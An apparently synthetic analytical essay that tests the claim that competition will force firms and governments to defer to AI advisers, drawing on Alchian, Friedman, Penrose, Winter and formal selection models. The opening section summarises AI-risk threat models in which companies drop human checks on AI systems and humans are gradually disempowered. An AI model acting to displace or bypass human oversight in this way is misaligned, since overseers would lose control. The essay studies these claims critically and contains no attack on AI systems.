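# When competition eliminates actors who ignore better advice: market selection arguments and AI advisers

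## The claim that competition removes those who ignore better advice

A market selection argument explains why a behaviour is common by pointing to what happened to those who behaved otherwise. Competition moves money, customers or territory towards actors whose behaviour happens to work and away from the rest, whatever they intended or understood. Economists have argued this way since 1950, mostly to defend treating firms as profit-maximisers even though their managers don't calculate how to maximise profit. In the past few years, writers on artificial intelligence have used the same reasoning to argue that if AI systems give better advice than human judgement does, firms and governments that override the advice will lose to those that follow it. Deference to AI would then become compulsory in practice, even though nobody had ordered it.

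A *deferring actor* is a firm, government or person that regularly acts on an adviser's recommendations, even when it cannot check the reasoning. A *non-deferring actor* has access to the same advice but regularly overrides or ignores it. For example, a hospital manager who adopts an AI system's staffing plan without being able to say why it is a good plan is deferring, while a colleague who reads the same plan and usually keeps the old rota is not. Philosophers ask when such deference is rational. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), for instance, considers a system more accurate than human experts and defends a "total evidence" view, on which people should weigh the system's output along with everything else they know. The competitive argument does not depend on whether deference is rational, because it predicts that deferring actors will come to control most resources even if many of them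 defer for bad reasons or for none.

### The argument as applied to AI

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, presents the claim in a story he labels speculative. Companies start by giving AI systems small jobs such as writing emails, and supervisors check the output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the companies drop the checks to save money. Later they give the systems open-ended tasks, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted", while those that go along will expand their influence.

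Hendrycks then argues for a different claim, that natural selection applies to AI agents. He takes three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Natural selection operates wherever all three hold, in biology or outside it. Hendrycks makes a reasonable case that they hold for AI agents, since agents differ in their goals and abilities, developers build them by copying and modifying earlier ones, and users adopt them at different rates. But a firm that overrides its AI system is not an AI agent. To extend the argument to firms, one would have to show that firms differ in how much they defer (surely true), that a firm's habit of deferring or overriding lasts from year to year (plausible), and that deferring firms grow faster *because* they defer. The last claim is the disputed one, and Hendrycks's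 paper makes it in the story rather than in the argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on his paper and again applies the conditions to AIs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states the claim most flatly. It says that decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." The paper's main thesis is that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this support for human interests would weaken as AI took over the work. The paper defends that thesis at length but gives only a few paragraphs to displacement, which is one of its premises. It argues that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation,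 so companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind, perhaps until they are no longer competitive. Similarly, a country that relies on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may be weaker than one that gives AI systems more power. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to turn to AI for advice on what laws to pass and even on what the law is, but the reason they give is that the advice is useful, not that politicians face pressure from rivals.

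The step from "at a disadvantage" to "displaced" leaves out how large the disadvantage is and who does the displacing. A disadvantage of 1% a year would lead to a very different history from one of 30% a year. The *performance gap* is the average difference in performance per period between deferring and non-deferring actors. Customers and lenders displace firms in a product market, a club's owner displaces a sports coach, and voters or a rival army may displace a government. The *selector* is whoever or whatever decides which actors continue, and the *selection criterion* is the result on which it acts. Better advice protects an actor only so far as it improves that result. A government might follow excellent advice on public health and lose the next election over petrol prices.

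Much of what Kulveit and colleagues say about incentives concerns cheap labour rather than advice. A company can run AI systems around the clock, copy them for the price of computing, and pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for them. A firm that replaces a call centre with software sees its costs fall within months. A firm that lets an AI system choose where to build its next factory gains only if the system chooses better than the board would have, and it may not find out for years. Evidence that the first firm beats its rivals is not evidence that the second will, though writers on the subject tend to treat it as such.

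Ziekenoppasser-Powell (2026), in *Adopt or Be Undercut*, adds a mechanism inside the firm, which is directors' duty to deliver economic efficiency. Once peer firms have used AI to cut their costs, those lower costs become the benchmark for all directors, and competition then enforces adoption. He sorts organisations into non-adopters, augmenters and AI-native ones, and he expects the non-adopters to exit. His subtitle includes the phrase "structural inevitability", but his abstract makes a weaker claim, that the AI-native form becomes an equilibrium only under specified conditions. One of his illustrations is AI in the UK's courts. Courts have no competitors that could undercut a judge who declines to use AI, so any pressure there presumably comes from budgets or ministers. That pressure could still produce deference to AI, but it would have little to do with competition.

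Deference to AI can also grow in other ways. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who supervise AI agents stop supervising them. Users who must approve many actions in a row stop reading what they approve ("approval fatigue"), and with long use they lose the skills they need to catch mistakes. This kind of deference would grow even without competition, as in a monopoly or a household, so a rise in deference alone is weak evidence that selection is at work.

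Not all proponents treat the outcome as fixed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) accepts that competition could force companies to replace employees they would prefer to keep, and therefore argues that law should protect human participation in important decisions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and objects to the design of such scenarios. He argues that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only ever reinforces the trend, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that they might not, because companies that grew rich on AI would spend the money on shaping policy and opinion. But Jedlička's point does apply to displacement, because voters, unions and regulators can change the selection criterion. If firms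 are fined for decisions that no human reviewed, for example, a firm that overrides its AI may have the advantage.

### Alchian's argument

The reasoning that all these writers use goes back to a dispute among American economists in the 1940s. Richard Lester had pointed out that businessmen do not set wages and output by the cost calculations in textbooks, and he concluded that the textbooks were wrong. Fritz Machlup replied that businessmen do, more or less, calculate that way. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian thought the dispute irrelevant because economists could make their predictions without knowing what anyone was thinking (Levallois 2008, *One Analogy Can Hide Another*).

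Alchian starts from the premise that nobody can foresee the result of an action. Each action has a range of possible results, and the ranges of different actions overlap. If one investment has a higher average return but a wider spread than another, Alchian calls it nonsensical to ask which maximises profit, since either might turn out ahead. "Maximise profit" therefore cannot guide a choice, though an observer can still say afterwards who made money. The same uncertainty applies to advice, because better advice shifts the range of likely results upwards, but in any given year many people who take it will still do worse than some who don't.

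Survival must therefore depend on results. Firms that make a profit survive, whatever their reasoning, and firms that make losses disappear. A firm doesn't need to make the largest possible profit. It only has to do better than its *actual* competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Alchian adds that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people rather than to careful people who gather facts.

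His best-known illustration has thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though none of the travellers knew, and an onlooker would probably call the drivers still moving wise. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, some of the stranded drivers set off again and the pattern of traffic changes, though no driver has changed route. This is *selection* in the strict sense, a change in the mix of actors because some shrink or leave while others grow or enter, without anyone changing behaviour. The illustration is unusually clear-cut, because a car without petrol stops, whereas a firm that ignores good advice very often survives.

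Another example in the same paper is closer to the AI case. Alchian supposes that wages rise and that every businessman truthfully tells a researcher he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm a few years later uses less labour. On this reasoning, interviews in which executives insist that they would never defer to a machine are no evidence against the AI claim, because it is a prediction about the population of firms rather than any one firm.

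Alchian uses an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to warn against inferring skill from survival. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won equally often. Alchian reports that a hundred-odd pairs will still be playing after ten years, and that if players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so will still be playing after a thousand. These figures are roughly right. In a fair game, the chance that a pair has not drawn level after *n* tosses is about √(2/(π*n*)), which for a million pairs gives some 78 after ten years and 8 after a thousand. The number still playing falls only with the square root of time, so waiting a hundred times longer removes just nine in ten of those who remained. Some pairs last this long even though no player has any skill. Similarly, a firm that has ignored its advisers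 for a century and still trades may have been right to ignore them, or it may have been lucky. Alchian says that one can infer nothing until one knows how many firms started, and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. He even suggests that the real world might have fewer long-lived firms than chance alone would produce.

Alchian then supposes that actors can think but are uncertain what works, so they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. On his account, many business conventions, such as standard markups and customary accounting ratios, are copied successes that have hardened into rules. This is *imitation*, in which the mix changes because actors switch to behaviour that they see succeed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) draws a related distinction between a selection effect that favours the least conscientious companies or countries and a race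 in which conscientious ones lower their own standards to keep up. Alchian also notes that copying relieves people of having to decide, and that those who depart from the usual rule are called innovators if they succeed but have no excuse if they fail. If following AI advice became the usual rule, managers would have the same reason to follow it whether or not it was good.

Firms can also learn from their own experience, by trial and error, and here Alchian is sceptical. He states two conditions for trial and error to lead to the best course of action:

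- The actor must be able to classify each trial as a success or a failure, which means comparing the result with what other actions would have produced.
- The path to the best position must rise all the way. A near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to go down.

Alchian thought the available evidence "overwhelmingly unfavorable" to both conditions. The first fails when conditions keep changing, because no one can compare this year's result with what another choice would have brought. For example, a company that tries deferring to an AI system sees that year's results, but not what they would have been if it had overridden the system. The second fails if deference costs money before it brings any gain, since a firm that judges by the early results will stop deferring. Where individuals cannot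 learn in this way, Alchian says, trial and error becomes "survival or death", and what works becomes apparent only in the economy as a whole.

Finally, the argument requires that some firms defer to AI. How common a behaviour becomes depends on both the chance that somebody tries it and the chance that it survives once tried. If no firm in an industry defers to AI, no firm can lose to one that does, however good the advice would have been.

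### The stronger version, and Kay's correction

Alchian's colleague Stephen Enke had urged him to write the argument up, and soon took it a step further. Enke (1951), in *On maximizing profits*, held that under strong enough competition economists could predict totals as if every firm knew how to secure the greatest possible long-run profit. Milton Friedman made the step famous in 1953. For Friedman, natural selection among firms helps to validate the hypothesis that they maximise profits, because the hypothesis sums up what it takes to survive. The intuition is that a firm which falls short will run through its own funds, or that capital will leave it for a better one. (Edith Penrose and later Sidney Winter disputed different parts of this reasoning.)

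The prediction that "those who resist will be displaced" relies on Friedman's version of the selection argument. Suppose customers pay 100 for a product that deferring firms can make for 90 and non-deferring firms for 95. All of them earn positive profits, so all survive by Alchian's criterion. The non-deferring firms go under only if the price drops below 95, which requires enough deferring rivals, with enough capacity, selling to customers who will switch for a small saving. Friedman's version starts from the outcome, with the price already at 90 and only the best-advised firms left. By themselves, Alchian's premises support only the much weaker claim that resisting firms face greater risk as deferring firms multiply.

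Later economists nonetheless attached Alchian's name to the stronger claim. Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, objects that Alchian "carefully and clearly rejected" the thesis named after him, that natural selection produces profit-maximising firms. Kay blames Friedman, who cited Alchian as an influence and whose reading others accepted without going back to Alchian's paper. The reading persists in *Uncertainty Evolution and Economic Theory by Armen Alchian*, where the International Center for Law & Economics credits Alchian with explaining how profit-maximising outcomes can emerge from firms that do not consciously maximise profits.

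Alchian's text supports Kay on the main point. Alchian says more than once that survival depends on positive profits, not maximum profits, and near the end he warns that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting actions to converge on the best one. But "clearly" is too strong. Alchian also writes that survival conditions may push the surviving firms *towards* an optimum that nobody can know, and a hasty reader could take that for Friedman's view. Levallois thinks the paper suited both camps because Alchian's argument was basically statistical, about populations of erratic individuals, with biology as an added analogy. Alchian told Penrose that the theory stood without that analogy. He probably meant that selection pushes firms in a particular direction, but he made no claim about how far.

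### What "weeded out" can mean

"Displaced", "outcompeted" and "exit" all suggest a firm closing, which is one possibility. Its customers and staff then go elsewhere, and its way of making decisions disappears.

Perhaps more often, the actor survives but shrinks. A bank that keeps human loan officers might fall from 20% of a market to 2%. A count of surviving banks would show no change, even though nearly all lending had moved to banks that defer to AI. For those concerned about human influence, this could matter as much as closure. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for the corresponding condition of humanity, in which people stay rich in absolute terms but decide less and less.

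An actor may also change its behavior under competitive threat. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, but they illustrate this kind of change better than extinction. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. The company itself survived, having moved to Edge, a browser built on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. Similarly, a firm that starts deferring to AI advice under competitive pressure would not appear in statistics on closures, even though this is what the claim predicts.

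Finally, a leader may lose the job while the organisation survives, as when shareholders dismiss a chief executive or citizens vote out a government. Whether deference increases then depends on the successor, who may have won the post for reasons unrelated to advice.

How far and how fast this selection goes depends mainly on four things. The intensity of competition is how readily the selector moves custom, credit or votes from a worse performer to a better one. Noise is variation in results unrelated to whether anyone followed the advice, and the more of it there is, the longer a badly advised actor can last on luck. Feedback lag is the time between following or ignoring advice and the result that the selector sees, and until then the selector has nothing to act on. Entry and exit determine whether departures change the mix of actors at all, since the firm that replaces a failed one may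 be no readier to defer to better advice.

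## What must be true for selection to favour the better-advised

Friedman's critics accepted that firms that keep losing money eventually close, but asked what else must be true for closures to leave the best decision-makers in charge of most resources. The prediction that AI-advised firms will displace other firms depends on the same conditions.

### Firms can change the conditions they compete under

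Edith Penrose's *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) was an early and influential criticism of Alchian's analogy with natural selection and of two analogies by the economist Kenneth Boulding. She argued that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ from organisms because people run them deliberately (her reasoning is reconstructed in Levallois, *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*). She also argued that treating an innovation as a chance mutation leaves it unexplained.

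This is a fairly weak objection to Alchian, since his predictions never depended on what businessmen were thinking. Deliberate choice just adds to the differences that competition selects among.

Penrose's objection is harder to answer when firms can change their environment. Unlike an animal, which can't change the climate to suit its coat, a firm can sign its customers to long contracts, change their tastes by advertising, or lobby for a rule that its rivals can't meet. For example, a law firm whose partners override AI advice might convince clients that human judgement is worth a premium, or convince the regulator to require it. The firm would then survive without making better decisions. Where influence is open to everyone, a defender of the selection argument can fairly reply that rivals are free to lobby and advertise too, and that good advice helps with both. But established firms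 often have more influence than newcomers.

Penrose also disliked the political effect of biological language. She wrote that it surrounds the growth of firms with "an aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability", and so draws attention away from human decisions and public policy. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to breeding a prize rose by sacrificing the buds around it. Her complaint also applies to the recent writers on AI who say that resisters "will" be displaced. According to Levallois, Penrose later came to praise evolutionary thinking in economics and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

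### Good behaviour has to last, and the firms that show it have to grow

Sidney Winter took Friedman's claim literally and tried to model it. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), he asked when selection among firms would produce the behaviour that Friedman assumed. He later recalled, in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), that the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions on several issues that Friedman had not mentioned.

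A firm's way of deciding must also persist. Competition moves resources to firms, not to decisions, so a firm's success spreads its way of deciding only if the firm still decides that way after it has grown. If a retailer profits in spring by following its purchasing software, but a new director overrides the software in autumn, the spring profits fund the autumn mistakes. If every firm chose at random each year whether to defer to advice, competition would still remove firms, but the survivors would be no more inclined to defer than the new entrants.

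Winter later helped answer his own objection. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Winter and Nelson (1982) held that firms act largely on routines, which last from year to year. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, routines act as the genes of the firms in their model. Deference to software may be an unusually durable routine, because a firm that has built a system into its ordering process would have to make an effort to stop using it. But the adviser itself is less durable, since a firm that defers for ten years may go through half a dozen models in that time. Its growth then reflects the quality of advice from systems that nobody uses any more.

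Luck can also persist. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's performance is the sum of skill and luck. When luck carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, very good results reflect luck more than skill, so selection on those results can work against the most skilled firms. For selection to favour better-advised firms, the benefits of good advice therefore have to last longer than a lucky streak.

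The other condition is that successful firms expand. A well-run restaurant with forty seats won't displace the badly run one next door if its owner doesn't want to expand, because the customers it turns away will eat there. Owners may also take out their profits instead of reinvesting them, or find that what worked in one kitchen fails in five. Friedman replied that a business that earns more acquires the resources to expand. The argument looks stronger for AI advisers than for human talent, since a firm can run the same system in every branch but can't copy a talented manager. But its rivals can usually buy the system too, and the performance gap closes as they do.

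Finally, selection is weak when competition is weak, because badly advised firms have enough slack to survive. Size can also protect them. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* summarises work by William Barnett, who predicted and found that large organisations which survive are weaker competitors than their survival suggests, because institutional advantages protect them from failure. Small organisations lack these advantages, so those that survive tend to be strong competitors. On this view, a bank that a government would not allow to fail could survive decades of overriding good advice, unlike a corner shop.

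Enke had already conceded that the argument requires strong competition. It therefore covers only some industries, and anyone who uses it has to say which. Winter (1987), in *Competition and Selection*, complained that economists had instead used the argument as an informal "crutch" for theories they already held. In his view, a good theory of the firm would specify when economists could and couldn't reasonably assume that firms maximise profits. It seems fair to hold a theory that firms must defer to AI to the same standard.

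Even where competition is strong, a trait can spread because it occurs alongside other traits that are advantageous. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Firms that defer to AI might grow because they are also young and well funded, and a founder who ignores all advice might prosper because her product is excellent. In either case, growth would be weak evidence of whether following the advice helps.

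### The ranking of rules can change as more firms adopt them

Winter and Nelson cautioned that the most profitable decision rule under one set of market conditions may not be the most profitable under another. Selection itself changes market conditions, because it changes what most firms do. This can produce *frequency dependence*, in which the payoff of a behaviour depends on how many others have adopted it.

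The payoff from following advice can fall as more firms follow it. If an AI system correctly tells a coffee chain that a town has no café, the first chain to open there makes money. If ten chains get the same advice and follow it, they split the customers ten ways, and the chain that ignored the system does best. Following the advice would then stop spreading once followers and non-followers earned the same, and both kinds of firm could survive indefinitely. The payoff can also rise as more firms follow the advice, as it may with pricing software if each landlord gains more when other landlords use it. The result then depends heavily on which rule starts ahead, and a worse rule with an early lead may keep out a better one.

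A defender can fairly answer that a really good adviser would allow for what the other chains were doing and send each to a different town. But this changes the claim from one about deferring to a particular system to one about doing whatever is best given what everyone else is doing. The second policy may never go out of date, but unlike deferring to a particular system, it is not a habit that an observer can identify in advance and count in a population of firms. The value of deferring to a particular system can disappear as more firms do it.

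In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) critically re-examined Winter's conditions, drawing on thirty more years of evolutionary theory. He also asked what "maximising" means when firms and their environment evolve together, and concluded that the answer is neither obvious nor straightforward. A firm might maximise this year's earnings, the total its owner will ever take out of it, or its chance of still existing in a century. These aims can require different decisions, and two formal results show that the aim a firm pursues can determine whether it survives.

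### Firms that grow from their own profits

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley 2002) begins with the setting most favourable to Friedman's argument. The model has no banks and no stock market. Each firm has one owner, who receives its revenue every period, spends some on consumption and uses the rest to buy inputs, which become products one period later. Some firms choose what to produce by maximising profit with the capital they have, while others follow different rules.

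Two quantities decide an owner's fate. The marginal return *R* is the extra revenue next period from one more unit of money in the firm. The discount factor *β*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to next period's satisfaction relative to this period's, so a patient owner has a *β* close to 1. Theorem 3.1 compares two owners by multiplying together, period after period, the ratio of their discounted returns. Suppose that

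(*β*₂*R*₂(1) / *β*₁*R*₁(1)) × (*β*₂*R*₂(2) / *β*₁*R*₁(2)) × … × (*β*₂*R*₂(*t*) / *β*₁*R*₁(*t*)) → 0 as *t* → ∞.

Then owner 2's share of all the capital in firms tends to zero, and so does her consumption.

The proof uses each owner's saving decisions. An owner invests until a unit of money is worth as much to her spent today as invested for tomorrow, so its worth today equals *βR* times its worth next period. Over many periods, the worth of money at the start divided by its worth at the end equals the product of the *βR* terms. This ratio has a ceiling for owner 1, because the economy's limited output caps her consumption and so keeps money from becoming worthless to her. If owner 1's product grows without limit relative to owner 2's, owner 2's ratio must therefore shrink to zero. Money must then become infinitely valuable to owner 2, so her consumption must fall toward zero even though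 she saves optimally in every period.

It follows that a profit-maximising firm drives out another firm under these conditions:

- The two owners have the same discount factor.
- With the same capital, the maximiser never earns less revenue than the other firm.
- Again and again, without end, it earns more by at least some fixed proportion.
- The other firm does not enjoy increasing returns as it invests more.

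For selection to favour a firm that defers to the advice over one that doesn't, the advice must never leave the deferring firm behind and must put it ahead repeatedly, not just in a single burst.

A more patient owner can outgrow a better-advised one. In the version of the model where owners reinvest a fraction *β* of revenue, a well-advised owner might earn 1.10 on each unit invested and have a *β* of 0.90, while a rival who ignores the advice earns 1.06 and has a *β* of 0.95. The well-advised firm's capital then changes by a factor of 0.90 × 1.10 = 0.99 each period and the rival's by 0.95 × 1.06 = 1.007, so the well-advised firm shrinks and the rival grows for as long as those returns last. Being the only supplier of something people need also protects a firm, however badly its owner decides, because the price of its product rises without limit as its output approaches zero.

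Even when every firm maximises profit, the efficient ones need not survive. Blume and Easley give an example with two goods, *x* and *y*, which customers want together. From one unit of input, firm 1 makes 1 unit of *x* and 0.1 of *y*, firm 2 makes 0.05 and 1, firm 3 makes 0.9 and 0.15, and firm 4 makes 0.3 and 0.7. Firms 1 and 2 together can beat any output of firms 3 and 4, so an efficient economy would use only firms 1 and 2. But if customers strongly dislike having one good without the other, prices swing. A firm that has grown large produces too much of its main product, so the price collapses and the firm's capital shrinks. In the next period, the other product is in excess. If the goods are complementary enough, the swings never die out and only the inefficient firms 3 and 4 remain.

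Firms 3 and 4 seem to survive because they make a slightly more even mix of *x* and *y*. Suppose, as an extreme case, that only *x* sells in one period and only *y* in the next. Because capital compounds, the two periods' outputs multiply, giving 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for firm 1 and 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 for firm 3, so firm 3 pulls ahead. In simulations, an entrepreneur who brought firm 1's technology into an economy of firms 3 and 4 lost her capital even when she started with a third of the total. But if firms 1 and 2 merged, the merged firm would drive out firms 3 and 4.

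Defenders could fairly object that this example requires customers who are extremely unwilling to substitute. When customers are more flexible, the model settles at the efficient outcome. But the example still shows that even if only maximisers survive, the economy need not end up as if the best firms ran it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had argued earlier that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should assume the selection process itself and work out its consequences. Blume and Easley think their results prove him right.

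### Firms with outside money

Unlike the firms in that model, real firms can borrow and sell shares. An investor who foresaw the price swings would not put money into a firm just before a slump. Blume and Easley therefore add a capital market to the model, but this weakens the selection argument.

If all investors forecast correctly, nobody funds an inefficient firm, so the outcome is efficient without any selection. Selection can operate only if some investors are wrong. A badly run firm then lasts as long as the investors who believe in it have money, regardless of its profits. Friedman allowed for this exception when he said that such a business could be kept going only by outside resources. In Blume and Easley's model, the exception can become permanent because the mistaken investors need not run out of money.

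In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an investor puts an eighth of her money into a technology that produces a fifth less than an available alternative. Her rival expects the prices that would hold if everybody invested sensibly. Those expectations are wrong as long as she has money to invest badly, so he misallocates his own capital too, and she can earn more than he does. She keeps a substantial share of the wealth permanently unless he starts with about 99.94% of it. Blume and Easley chose his investment rule by hand, and they note that other rules of the same form would let him take everything. The example shows that outside money can keep a badly run firm alive forever, but not how often that happens.

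For AI advice, this matters most when a company's backers will tolerate losses. A company backed by a wealthy founder, a state bank or a loyal parent company can override good advice at a loss for many years. Whether a competitor displaces it depends on what those backers believe, and they may share the company's distrust of the advice.

### Why an owner who maximises dividends is certain to fail

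The firms in Blume and Easley's model face no random shocks. Dutta and Radner (1999) added random shocks in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* and reached almost the opposite of Friedman's conclusion.

Dutta and Radner model a firm that starts with capital *y*. Its earnings are random, with mean *m* and variance *s* per year, and the owner decides when to take money out. Its capital equals the starting capital plus accumulated earnings minus withdrawals, and the firm fails when its capital first reaches zero. The owner wants to maximise the expected sum of withdrawals, discounted at an interest rate *r*. Dutta and Radner take this as the natural meaning of profit, since an owner who maximised earnings alone would never withdraw anything.

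1. A pound left in the firm is a pound the owner could have today. Leaving it there makes sense only if it adds more than a pound to *V*, the expected value of everything she will withdraw.
2. When capital is low, an extra pound is worth far more than a pound, because it may prevent bankruptcy. As capital builds up, each further pound prevents less, so its value falls.
3. At some level of capital, *b**, an extra pound is worth exactly a pound: *V*′(*b**) = 1. The best policy is to withdraw nothing below *b** and to withdraw everything above it at once.
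4. The firm's capital therefore never stays above *b**, however well it does. Each time capital stands at *b**, there is some probability *p* that a run of losses will take it to zero before it returns.
5. The chance of getting through *n* such episodes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which tends to zero. The firm fails with certainty, and the expected time until it does is finite.

An owner who withdraws less can avoid this. If she takes out a constant amount *w* per year, and *w* is less than *m*, her firm's capital tends to grow, and the firm survives forever with probability 1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

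Suppose average earnings are £1 million a year, with a standard deviation of £2 million, and the interest rate is 5%. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, *b** is then about £8.4 million. A dividend-maximising firm that starts with this much capital lasts about 121 years on average, and its expected dividends have a present value of £20 million. If the owner instead takes £0.8 million a year from the same starting capital, the firm has a 57% chance of never failing, but the dividends are worth only about £13.4 million, a third less. An interest rate of 10% would lower *b** to £5.7 million and the maximising firm's expected life to about 27 years.

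Investors would fund an owner who gives up that much if the firm could earn more than the market requires, since the owner could then pay them the going rate and still keep extra capital in the business. Dutta and Radner consider this the normal case, because firms differ in how productive they can be. The selection argument works in their model only if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, and any delay, however short, makes it fail. Cheap AI advice might bring an industry closer to unlimited, instant copying by making firms more alike, though they would still differ in their locations, patents and staff.

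When new firms enter every year, those that survive forever accumulate while the dividend-maximisers eventually go out of business, so the maximisers' share of all firms tends to zero. This could take a very long time. If ten maximising firms like the one above and one immortal firm entered each year, the number of maximisers would level off at about 1,200, and the immortal firms would need about 1,200 years to match it.

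There are other reasons for caution about the result. Shareholders might take over a firm that kept accumulating cash, and Dutta and Radner accept that this threat could limit hoarding, though perhaps not end it. Their result also concerns the number of firms, not how much money they hold. They mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which owners who aim to survive come to make up most of the population, but the few remaining profit-maximisers hold most of the wealth. If what matters is who controls resources, selection arguably favours the maximisers in that model.

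### What the advice is better at

An adviser who tells the owner in Dutta and Radner's model to withdraw everything above £8.4 million is giving her the best possible advice, given what she wants, but every firm whose owner follows it will fail. The claim that competition favours the better-advised conflates different meanings of "better", such as serving the owner's goals and keeping the firm alive.

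Advice is better on average if those who follow it do better as a group, which can be true even when most of them do worse. Take a strategy that doubles a firm's capital in good years and cuts it to 40% in bad ones, with even odds. The average gain is 20% a year. But a good year and a bad year together leave the firm with 80% of what it had, so after ten of each it has about 11% left. Over those twenty years the average across all followers rises 38-fold, because a few of them become enormously rich. (Blume and Easley conjecture that in uncertain markets, selection favours rules with a high average *logarithm* of revenue, which would count heavily against this strategy.)

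Advice is better for an actor if it serves that actor's aims in its circumstances. A system trained on the records of a thousand hospitals may improve staffing in most of them but worsen it in a rural one with unusual patients. That hospital's manager would be right to override the system's advice, even though she would appear to be ignoring better advice.

Competition selects only for advice that is better on the selection criterion, and such advice can be bad by the actor's own standards. For example, newspaper editors may want well-informed readers but use software that recommends the headlines that bring in the most advertising. Editors who follow the software may get newspapers they consider worse, but more money to expand with. Editors who override it may lose their readers even if they are right about journalism.

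## How long elimination takes

Even if competition favours the better-advised, and firms keep their habits long enough for Winter's conditions to hold, "will be displaced" could mean within six years or a hundred and fifty. A small model shows roughly what the time depends on, though its numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real industry.

### A steady difference in growth

Suppose that deferring and non-deferring firms each start with half of an industry's sales. Nobody enters, leaves or changes behaviour, but the sales of deferring firms grow faster by *s* a year, compounded continuously. If *D* and *N* are the total sales of the deferring and non-deferring firms, then

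*N*(*t*)/*D*(*t*) = *N*(0)/*D*(0) × e^(−*st*).

The ratio *N*/*D* is the odds that a randomly chosen pound of sales went to a non-deferring firm. These odds are multiplied by e^(−*s*) each year. The non-deferring firms' share therefore takes ln(19)/*s* years to fall from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 5% (odds of 1 to 19). That is about 147 years if *s* is 2%, 29 years if it is 10%, and 6 years if it is 50%.

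The same result can be written as an equation for the deferring share, *x*:

d*x*/d*t* = *s* × *x*(1 − *x*).

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, derives this equation for disciplined and impulsive traders, but lets *s* vary with *x*. Because of the term *x*(1 − *x*), the share changes fastest near one half and slowly near 0 and 1. If deferring firms start with only 1% of sales, they need ln(99)/*s* years to reach half, which is 46 years even at a gap of 10%, so an observer could watch for decades and reasonably conclude that nothing was happening.

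The gap *s* is a difference in growth, and better decisions may not widen it much. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, found only a weak relationship between manufacturers' productivity and their growth in each of the four countries they studied: France, Germany, the UK and the US. The relationship may also be getting weaker. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that employment at US businesses had become less responsive to their productivity. So a firm whose AI adviser makes it 10% more productive should not expect to grow 10% faster than its rivals every year.

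### Luck, and who has to see through it

Now suppose that each firm's growth also varies for reasons unrelated to advice, with a standard deviation *σ* of 10 points a year, independently across firms and years. Over *t* years, a deferring firm's expected lead over one non-deferring rival grows to *st*, while the standard error of the difference between them grows to *σ*√(2*t*). By the usual (arbitrary) standard of two standard errors, the lead becomes distinguishable from luck when *st* = 2*σ*√(2*t*), which gives

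*t* = 8*σ*²/*s*².

Halving the gap doubles the time to elimination but quadruples the time to detection.

| Gap in growth per year | Years for the non-deferring share to fall from 50% to 5% | Years to tell two firms apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 294 | 800 |
| 2 points | 147 | 200 |
| 5 points | 59 | 32 |
| 10 points | 29 | 8 |
| 50 points | 6 | under 1 |

If the gap is below about 2.7 points, deferring firms would take over the industry before anyone could tell which firm had the better adviser from the results of a single pair of firms. If the gap is 2 points and luck is normally distributed, the better-advised firm is still behind after ten years in about a third of pairs.

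Noise slows detection, but it need not slow deferring firms' takeover of the market, because customers don't have to know which firms defer. If there are many firms of each kind, luck mostly cancels out within each group, and the groups' total sales diverge at roughly *s* a year. Comparing the averages of a hundred firms of each kind would reveal a 2-point gap in two years rather than 200. Noise hinders selection far more when one selector has to judge one actor, as when a club's owner judges a coach or voters judge a government.

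Luck also has to be independent across firms to cancel out. Firms that follow the same AI system share its mistakes, so luck might cancel out among a hundred of them only as much as it would among a handful of firms that each decide for themselves.

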